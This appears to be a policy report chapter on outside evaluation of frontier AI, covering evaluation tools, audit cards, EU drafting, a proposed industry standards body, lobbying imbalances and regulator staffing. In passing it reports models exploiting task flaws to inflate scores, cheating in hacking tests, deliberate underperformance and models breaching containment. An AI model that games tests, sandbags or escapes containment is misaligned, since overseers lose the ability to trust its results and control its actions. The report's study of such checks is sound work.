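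The AI Office seems likely to get the most from a small evaluation unit if companies supply most of the evidence and the office's staff repeat the most important tests and a random sample of the others. A provider that does not know which claims the office will check has a good reason to make all of them accurate. Outside experts would help with subjects the office does not know well. Licensing would become more useful once evaluators agree on methods for particular tasks.

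## How do outside groups shape evaluation standards and good practice?

Evaluators more often come to share a method by copying it than by voting on it. One group publishes a tool, a test or a reporting form, and others adopt it because it saves them work. This gives groups with little money and no legal power a way to gain influence. They can also comment on official codes or join standards committees, which takes longer but can produce rules that companies have to follow.

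### Inspect, a free tool that others adopted

The AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software tool for testing AI models, in 2024. Inspect handles jobs that nearly every evaluation needs, such as sending prompts, giving the model tools and having a second model grade the answers, so users can spend more time writing good tasks. The institute then released dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024, a kit for testing agents in sandboxes in August 2025, and later a tool for analysing transcripts.

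Evaluators need guidance on how to run a good evaluation as well as software, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an engineering playbook in June 2026. *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* describes it as a record of the methods and practices AISI staff developed while testing frontier models.

The best evidence that others rely on Inspect comes from METR, which had already built its own testing software, Vivaria. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR moved its time-horizon tests to Inspect and re-evaluated models with it. Because METR had a working system, it probably expected more than a small benefit from switching. The engineering playbook is too new to have a comparable record.

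Groups that use Inspect also adopt design choices made by AISI's engineers, though AISI cannot require anyone to use it. If a tool stopped every agent after 100 messages by default, many groups would probably test with that limit without discussing whether it was sensible.

### Tests that companies run on themselves

Outsiders can also write a test that companies adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported scores on SecureBio's virology questions in their system cards. Once several companies report scores on the same test, customers and journalists can ask why another company left it out.

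A company that runs an outside group's test itself still controls the conditions, including how to treat suspicious answers. That choice can greatly change the result. METR first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks. A company running the test itself could have published the higher figure and truthfully said that it had used METR's tasks.

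### What an audit card discloses

Readers can spot such choices only if the evaluator reports them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard format for this in *Audit Cards*. An audit card accompanies an evaluation's results and explains the circumstances under six headings:

| Heading | What the evaluator discloses |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Who did the work, their expertise and their conflicts of interest |
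| Scope | Which system and which risks they examined |
| Methodology | How they tested the system and judged the results |
| Resource access | What access, information, time and computing power they had |
| Process integrity | How the developer or anyone else could influence the work |
| Review mechanisms | Who checked the findings and how others can challenge them |

Most of the reports Staufer and colleagues examined omitted important details, such as the auditors' backgrounds or type of access. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol would do well on process integrity because it disclosed OpenAI's right of approval, but it would be incomplete on resource access because it did not state the testing period.

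OpenAI's playbook also has a reporting list, which calls for more technical detail. Evaluators should state what claim they are testing, describe the tasks, and identify the exact system, including its tools and safeguards. They should report the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money. They should also explain how they drew out the model's abilities and how they checked for cheating, refusals, deliberate underperformance and test answers the model had already seen.

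OpenAI also wants the expected cost of each success where that makes sense. Suppose a hacking agent succeeds once in 20 attempts and each attempt costs $10. An attacker who could keep trying would pay about $200 on average for a successful break-in, even though a 5% success rate sounds reassuring.

OpenAI's list does not include who chose or paid the evaluators, or whether the company edited their report. A report could therefore cover every item without mentioning that OpenAI had approved it. An audit card would disclose the approval but might include too little detail about the agent's software. Evaluators could easily combine the two, since most of the information already exists when they write the report.

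### How the EU's Code changed between drafts

Outside groups had a more direct say in the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The text on outside evaluation changed considerably:

| Version | What companies would have to do before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure enough independent expert testing, with much left to their judgement |
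| Third draft, March 2025 | Obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, unless the model was similarly safe to one already shown to comply |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Obtain outside model evaluations, unless the model is similarly safe to another or they cannot find a qualified evaluator |

Groups that wanted outside testing by default mostly got it. The final Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search for an evaluator, which matches the four weeks that the think tank interface had proposed. This suggests that the drafters listened to such proposals, but does not prove that interface persuaded them.

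The change from "assessments" to "model evaluations" was a loss for outside groups. An outside group that assesses everything a company does about a risk can find that the company's argument is weak, as METR did when it criticised Anthropic's reliance on a small staff survey. A group hired only to test the model might never see that argument.

Researchers had more success with the Code's rules for evaluators who test models after release. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for good-faith testing or train on their test questions without permission, and generally may not delay publication for more than 30 working days. These protections resemble the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. The Code gives evaluators who test models before release no comparable right to publish.

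Companies also had better access to the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that model developers attended dedicated workshops with the drafting chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. The chairs had good reason to ask developers what was practical, but they could have invited evaluators to the same meetings. Evaluators could have pointed out when a company described as impractical something it had already done elsewhere.

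### Company guidance and evaluators' own terms

Companies also write guidance for evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practices among the large developers that belong to the forum. It covers three uses of outsiders: checking a company's own tests, applying different methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. To check a company's tests, an outsider might rerun one in which a model fell just short of a danger threshold.

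The table compares this guidance and OpenAI's playbook with the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators.

| | Frontier Model Forum | OpenAI | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the minimum information necessary, sometimes with controlled use of the model | Advice on getting the best performance, and reasoning text where evaluators need it | Equivalent to the company's highly privileged employees |
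| Selection | Developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors | Not covered | Several organisations per company, independent of AI companies |
| Publication | Clear reporting, with rules for sharing findings left to future work | Detailed list of what to report, but no right to publish | Findings and evidence, with only narrow, time-limited redactions |

They agree more on technique than the table suggests. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to document their methods and admit their limitations. It also accepts that results are more convincing when several independent groups reach them by different methods. OpenAI says that if a model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the report should call the score a lower bound, as METR and AISI do. OpenAI also gives METR and Apollo Research its models' reasoning text, which both have used since GPT-5.

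The main disagreement on access is about who has to justify it. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, an assessor needs a reason for each extra piece of information. Apollo Research's rule is that outsiders should normally get what the company's own testers had, so the company has to justify withholding anything. Apollo's rule is better for investigations, because evaluators often discover what they need only after they begin, as METR's team did at OpenAI.

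Some of the difference arises because the groups had different kinds of work in mind. An outsider who reruns one biology test does not need to talk privately with staff, while an evaluator examining a company's internal monitoring probably does. But no type of evaluation requires the company to control whether others can see the result.

OpenAI's technical advice can favour OpenAI too. For comparisons between models, its playbook suggests an open-source agent interface such as Codex CLI, which OpenAI built and which may well work better with OpenAI's models than with a competitor's. The playbook also allows a fixed set of interfaces, which would be fairer if one came from each developer.

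### The companies' plan for a standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body to test models before release, funded mostly by industry so that it could hire excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called publicly for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

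The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised the president against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). By late September, the three companies planned to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without the government, by the end of the year or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

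The authority would set standards for testing before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain unclear. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of the original reporting, adds that the planners had not decided who could join or whether the authority would test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations.

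Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The danger is real, because a common standard can impose costs that only the largest companies can pay. Companies that cooperate also face legal risk, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that antitrust law may deter them from working together on safety even when doing so is clearly beneficial. A body that sets a common form for reporting incidents should raise fewer objections than one that decides which models may go on sale.

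The power to certify auditors would give the companies the most influence over outsiders. Together they could exclude an evaluator that had embarrassed one of them, which no company can do alone today. According to 李, the planners also considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, as a scientific adviser, although they had not approached everyone on their list. Barnes would bring badly needed expertise, but she would have a conflict of interest if METR needed certification from the body she advised.

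The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the model for the companies' plan, has federal oversight, and most brokerage firms must join it. The companies' plan has neither federal oversight nor compulsory membership, so it omits the more important parts of the model. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers should inform safety standards but not set them alone, and that government should have the final authority. Until Congress acts, the companies could at least give evaluators and consumer groups enough votes to block a weak standard.

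### Who can afford a seat on a committee?

Formal standards bodies are, in principle, open to more people. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited civil society and academics, as well as industry and government, to help write an American framework for managing the risks of frontier models (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). ANSI accredits the committee writing the framework.

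Accepting such an invitation is expensive. Suppose an employee costs a nonprofit $100,000 a year, spends one day a week on a committee and makes three trips at $3,000 each. That comes to $29,000 a year before membership fees. The International Organization for Standardization says its standards usually take about three years to develop, so following one from start to finish would cost about $87,000.

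Large companies can afford to pay staff to work with many standards bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine bodies that OpenAI takes part in or helped to found. They include the main international committee on AI standards and the new Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessors. A nonprofit that spent a day a week on each of the nine would need almost two full-time employees.

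Corporate Europe Observatory looked at 143 members of the committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. Membership figures do not show who wrote the text or won the arguments. The imbalance in working hours may be even larger, because a company can pay someone to draft proposals between meetings.

Governments and standards bodies have tried several remedies:

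- The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. They can comment, but national standards bodies cast the deciding votes.
- The EU-funded StandICT programme has given grants to individual experts.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lets anyone join its mailing lists for free.

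Grants seem the most useful of these for AI evaluation, because they can fund a specialist's work between meetings. Open mailing lists remove fees and most travel, but reading hundreds of messages still takes time. A consumer organisation may also have to cover dozens of subjects with a few staff, none of whom has tested an AI agent.

Government institutes could represent some of the groups that cannot attend standards meetings. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes are particularly well placed because they have technical staff, international contacts and the standing to bring people together. AISI has the most experience of the three government teams. But companies give it access voluntarily, so it might hesitate to propose a rule they strongly dislike. For that reason, independent evaluators still need their own seats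 at these meetings.

### The danger of fixing a test too early

A committee can also do harm by standardising a test before anyone knows whether it works. Employers in New York City must pay for a yearly audit that does not measure a hiring tool's accuracy, even if a better measure exists. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) uses standards on fairness and bias as a case study and finds significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it.

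Tests of frontier models go out of date even faster. If a committee had fixed the token budget for hacking tasks at 2.5 million, a company could have run the official test and honestly reported a time horizon about one-seventh as long as the one AISI measured with a larger budget.

Supporters of early standards can reply that a committee could require evaluators to state the budget they used and whether the score was still rising when they stopped, without setting the budget itself. That rule would have been useful in 2024 and would still be useful now, because it helps readers interpret a test without requiring everyone to run the same one. Researchers could also find out more easily which methods work, by comparing evaluations that differed in one known respect.

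Reporting rules can also go out of date. Evaluators used to test most models as chatbots, so an early reporting form might have had no space for an agent's tools or its ability to retry failed actions. It could also easily have omitted cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A committee would need to review the form at least once a year.

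Evaluators could also complete a form without doing careful work. "We checked for deliberate underperformance" could describe a month of experiments or one quick look at a transcript. Evaluators should therefore have to state on the form how many transcripts people read, what they were looking for and what they found. A regulator could check some of the answers against the original records.

Committees can already standardise disclosure and settled matters such as how to calculate a margin of error or confirm which model version was tested. They should leave scaffolding, token budgets and tests for deception to guidance that evaluators can revise within weeks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has taken a similar approach in its 2026 updates, which cover both the practices its members agree on and open questions.

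## How do groups without company resources advise policymakers?

Legislators and officials decide whether companies have to follow the good practices that evaluators agree on. AI companies employ people full time to talk to these policymakers. A civil society group may have only one or two people who follow AI policy, so it has to choose carefully when to speak and what to ask for.

### Money, staff and meetings

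OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the US federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a Washington watchdog group. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). If each employee costs $100,000 a year, a nonprofit could employ 300 people with $7.5 million a quarter.

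POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Civil society's spending on policy work is harder to total, because nonprofits that lobby file the same reports as companies, but publishing research does not count as lobbying. A total would therefore leave out much of their policy work. Some outside groups also have plenty of money. METR's $71 million in commitments over six months is nearly twice what the three companies spent on federal lobbying in almost three years. But that money mostly pays for evaluations, and US law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying.

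Companies can also spend on elections. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million before the 2026 midterms to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, and to groups that hide their donors. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by super PACs that want tighter limits on AI and $27.9 million by those that want looser ones. The first source counts donations, including Anthropic's, while the second counts spending that super PACs had reported by 6 November. Charities may not support or oppose candidates, so a research group that is a charity cannot respond with campaign spending of its own.

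The technology industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50% more than four years earlier, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025). Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports an estimated 890 full-time technology lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023. Google has had 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 election, according to a Financial Times count cited in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026).

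The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (2026) and LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) compare business with civil society directly:

| Measure | Business | Civil society | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with commissioners' offices, 2025 | 69% | 16% | The Good Lobby |
| Meetings with the office of the commissioner for simplification | 84% | 7% | The Good Lobby |
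| Attendees at five workshops before the Digital Omnibus | 114 of 138 | 9 of 138 | LobbyControl |

The Digital Omnibus is a package of changes to EU digital law, including the AI Act. The meeting figures cover all subjects, so they are only a rough guide to meetings about AI policy. Campaign groups compiled most of the spending figures from what companies declare, and LobbyControl considers the register unreliable. LobbyControl left out 16 of the 189 largest declared budgets because they looked implausibly high, and it suspects that some big companies report too little.

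A European Commission spokesperson said that civil society, small businesses and academics had "equal opportunity to provide input" on the omnibus, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Tech Rules Face US Pressure*. The attendance figures do not show whether the Commission invited few groups or few could come, but a group with nobody free to attend gains little from an open invitation.

### What each channel demands

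| Channel | What a group needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | Someone who can read a draft closely before the deadline | Officials may receive hundreds |
| Model legal text | A lawyer and an engineer who agree on every definition | Legislators can change a crucial word |
| Briefings and testimony | A specialist who can answer unexpected questions | The audience may soon move to other jobs |
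| Placements in government offices | A specialist's salary for a year or two | Whoever pays the salary may seem to buy influence |
| Expert panels | Regular unpaid or modestly paid time, and no disqualifying ties | Officials decide whether to act |
| Joint letters | One request that every signatory accepts | Compromise can make the request vague |
| Public evidence reviews | Dozens of authors and many months | The review dates quickly |

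Written comments are the cheapest way for these groups to advise policymakers, and they work best when an official can use them without further research. Suppose a draft law requires developers to give evaluators "adequate access." Proposing replacement text, such as "the same model versions, tools and token budgets that the developer's own testers used," would help more than replying that the phrase is vague. Proposing text takes longer because the writer has to know what testers use.

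Briefings let officials ask questions, but they also give organisations a chance to promote their own work. At an event described in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Conrad Stosz of Transluce said independent evaluation was perhaps the most efficient intervention his organisation had identified. The panel also concluded that the field badly lacks resources. Both claims may be right, but Transluce evaluates models, so a congressional aide should also ask someone with no stake in the field's growth.

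A joint letter can show policymakers that a request has support from both left and right. In September 2026, more than two dozen groups from across the political spectrum asked the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). A month earlier, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, had argued that secret testing rules could not build public trust. Supporters and opponents of strict regulation could agree on this request because both needed to read the rules. But the administration later withheld key documents even from a nonprofit that had sued for them.

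Evidence reviews are the most ambitious way these groups advise policymakers. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit where Britain announced its testing institute. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, and the second, published in February 2026, had more than 100. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers, but the writing team controlled the content.

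The report summarises research and makes no policy recommendations, so an official can cite it without taking a side. But it relies mostly on public evidence and soon goes out of date. Two shorter updates came out in late 2025 because a year between editions was too long. Even so, the second edition appeared two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which changed many governments' view of AI hacking.

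### How one group turned research into advice

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) has made related arguments through several of these channels. In CDT's survey of assessment methods, published in January 2025, Bogen told assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they tested. In April, CDT (2025) commented on the draft of California's expert report on frontier AI and welcomed its focus on "evidence-seeking policy," meaning rules that bring out the information regulators and the public need.

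Companies hold much of the evidence of harm from AI, so a government that waits for better evidence before regulating, as opponents of regulation often recommend, may never get it. An evidence-seeking law would start with duties such as reporting incidents and disclosing test results, and legislators could use what they learned to decide whether stricter rules were necessary.

CDT then worked with the Ada Lovelace Institute on the interviews with practitioners, which Groves and colleagues turned into seven recommendations for policymakers. In September 2026, CDT published an overview of American proposals for outside assessment, together with *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which explains how such schemes can go wrong.

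CDT warns of three kinds of failure, and a legislator can check a bill for each of them:

- **The assessment misses the most important causes of risk.** A bill that requires tests only of released models would ignore what agents do inside the company. It could cover internal use as well.
- **It neglects the harms that affect people most.** Assessors who test only for catastrophic attacks could approve a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice. Affected people could help choose what assessors examine.
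- **It protects companies more than the public.** If passing an audit shielded a company from lawsuits, a weak audit could leave injured people worse off than no audit. The bill could keep their right to sue.

CDT's example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which required independent audits but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The example is useful to legislators because anyone who proposes another audit requirement has to explain why it would work better.

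### How many staff does a regulator need?

Outsiders can also influence a regulator's budget. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a European think tank, found the AI Office's projected staff and funding inadequate for its enforcement duties. It recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Officials can challenge a staffing estimate only if they can see the workload behind it. Suppose an office tests ten models a year for four risks, and each test takes three people 20 working days. That comes to 10 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 2,400 working days. If each employee has about 200 days a year for this work, the office needs 12 people just to run the tests. If each test takes 40 days, it needs 24. It also needs people to design tests, question companies, secure the computers and prepare legal cases, so the total depends heavily on how much of this work the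 office plans to do itself.

The Institute for Progress published this kind of working for the American testing centre. IFP went through the tasks that the government had given the centre and estimated the cost of staff for each group:

| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
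| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Total | $52.0 million |

At $350,000 per person, $52 million would pay for about 149 people. IFP budgets for one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, then adds 10% for overheads. It then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and another 8% for computing power. These additions bring the total to roughly $74–79 million, a little less than IFP's published figure of up to $84 million. IFP has published the full spreadsheet, so officials can look for the source of the difference.

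Two of IFP's assumptions look optimistic. It assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major changes, which would let the centre move engineers to other work, but Britain's Zero Energy range lost most of its value after one use. It also assumes that computing would cost only about $5 million a year, which would pay for fewer than 2,000 runs at $2,600 each, the cost of running one of the longest software tasks. The centre might therefore need more than $84 million, unless companies gave it free use of their models.

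IFP's comparison with Britain is less useful. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does, but the cost of testing a model does not rise in proportion to a government's budget.

The posts that the European Commission plans for 2027 would bring the AI Office's evaluation and compliance units to about 111 people, 49 short of Pour Demain's target of 160. Pour Demain did not necessarily cause the increase, since the office was about to gain new powers and needed more staff anyway. Christoph notes that the Digital Omnibus would give the office further duties, including sole supervision of some products built on general-purpose models, so even 160 could be too few.

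### The EU's scientific panel

The 60 members of the EU's scientific panel have a formal role in enforcement, which most advisers lack. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 as individuals, not as representatives of their employers. The AI Act requires the Commission to choose people for their expertise and their independence from AI providers, with a fair balance of gender and nationality. Members may not work for a provider during their term and must publish a declaration of interests.

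The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a specific risk across the EU or should be classified as a model with systemic risk. The alert must identify the provider's contact point and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The AI Office can then investigate, and may evaluate the model.

This procedure suits people without inside information because it requires only a reasonable suspicion. Suppose researchers found that an open-weight model gave working advice on making a pathogen, and that a closed model from the same company had similar abilities. The panel could explain why the public results were worrying and leave the AI Office to obtain the company's records, without having to prove that the closed model's safeguards were weak. When the panel needs information from a provider for its own work, it can also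 ask the Commission to request it. But the Commission does not have to act on even a well-argued alert.

The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen on 9 October and then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment. Asking about every case was a good choice, because a company asked only about the incidents in the news could have left out others.

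On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and began planning work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation and social harms, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel's sixty part-time experts can advise on all of these but cannot replace full-time evaluators. Members may be most useful when they disagree with the AI Office's priorities, and the Office has invited them to suggest their own topics.

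### Saying what a test does and does not show

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a useful warning for advisers. An expert may learn little from visiting a company and may get a solid result using an ordinary account. Policymakers need to know exactly what the evidence supports, whatever access the expert had.

An adviser can do this by separating the result from its interpretation, then identifying what information would answer the remaining questions. The table shows this approach for two tests from earlier sections and one invented result.

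| Evidence | Fair statement | Overstatement | Question for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy range in 12 of 12 runs | It can break into this network with its safeguards off and nobody defending it | Any customer could use it to break into a company | How often have your safeguards stopped similar attempts? |
| More than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 answers to invented teenagers were harmful | ChatGPT often answered these 60 prompts dangerously | Half of teenagers' conversations with ChatGPT are harmful | How often do users who seem to be under 18 raise these subjects? |
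| An agent did not misbehave in 300 independent tests | It probably misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tasks like these | The agent is safe | What did your own tests find, including on earlier versions? |

The most valuable part of the advice is often a question for the company, because an official with legal powers can send it. The scientific panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are an example.

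If a system card does not mention a test for sabotage, an adviser can say only that the company has not reported one, since it may still have run the test. The advice should also give the date and version of the model, because a minister may read it months later, when customers are using a different one.

### Does the advice change decisions?

There is good experimental evidence that research can change policy when the change is cheap and uncontroversial. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. This result may not carry over to rules for AI companies, which have rich opponents, because few people lobby against reminder letters.

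Evidence on contested rules is less encouraging. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules. They found that businesses' comments influenced the final rules, while other groups' comments had no clear effect. Business comments might have had more influence because they were more detailed or easier to act on, which would be a reason for civil society groups to put more work into fewer comments.

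There is little research on AI evaluation itself. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) analysed public evidence of how companies responded to outside evaluations. This method cannot detect changes that companies did not disclose, and a company may credit an evaluator with a change it had already planned. Because the paper studies companies' decisions, it provides little evidence about whether advice affects laws.

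California is probably the clearest example of legislators accepting part of an expert review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supported transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. SB 53, which became law a few months later, included the first three but did not require outside assessment. The report gave legislators respectable support for the measures they adopted, which they may have wanted anyway, but it did not overcome opposition to outside assessment.

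In Brussels, more than 130 civil society groups and trade unions called for an end to attempts to reopen the EU's main digital laws, including the AI Act, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. The Digital Omnibus passed anyway, and The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the omnibus had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares industry's requests with the Commission's proposed text and finds close matches. The matches are good reason to suspect industry influence, but officials who already wanted simpler rules could have written similar text.

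### Do the advisers think too much alike?

Many advisers on AI safety share funders as well as opinions. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The foundation has paid for research on AI risk and supported the Horizon fellowships, which place AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. A congressional aide could therefore hear the same view from a Horizon fellow, a think tank and a university researcher without realising that one foundation supported all three.

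Bak-Coleman makes a related criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, some of whose members also advise governments. Its independence standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. When he criticized the forum earlier, people involved in it pointed him to the standard. He was not persuaded, and he is right on this point, because readers cannot judge a conflict of interest that nobody has to disclose.

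Defenders of the fellowships can reply that the government office chooses the fellow and directs the work. They can also say that foundations funded AI safety research when few others would, so banning their money would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Both replies are reasonable, but they answer the charge of corruption better than the charge that the fellows' focus is too narrow. An honest adviser who has spent ten years studying how AI might escape human control may still give too little attention to AI used in hiring or in deciding benefit claims.

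Policymakers can reduce this problem by asking for advice from people who disagree. They should ask who pays for each adviser's work and whether those donors have large investments in AI. The scientific panel's public declarations provide only part of this information, because a member could declare a foundation grant without anyone learning that the foundation's main donor owns shares in an AI company.
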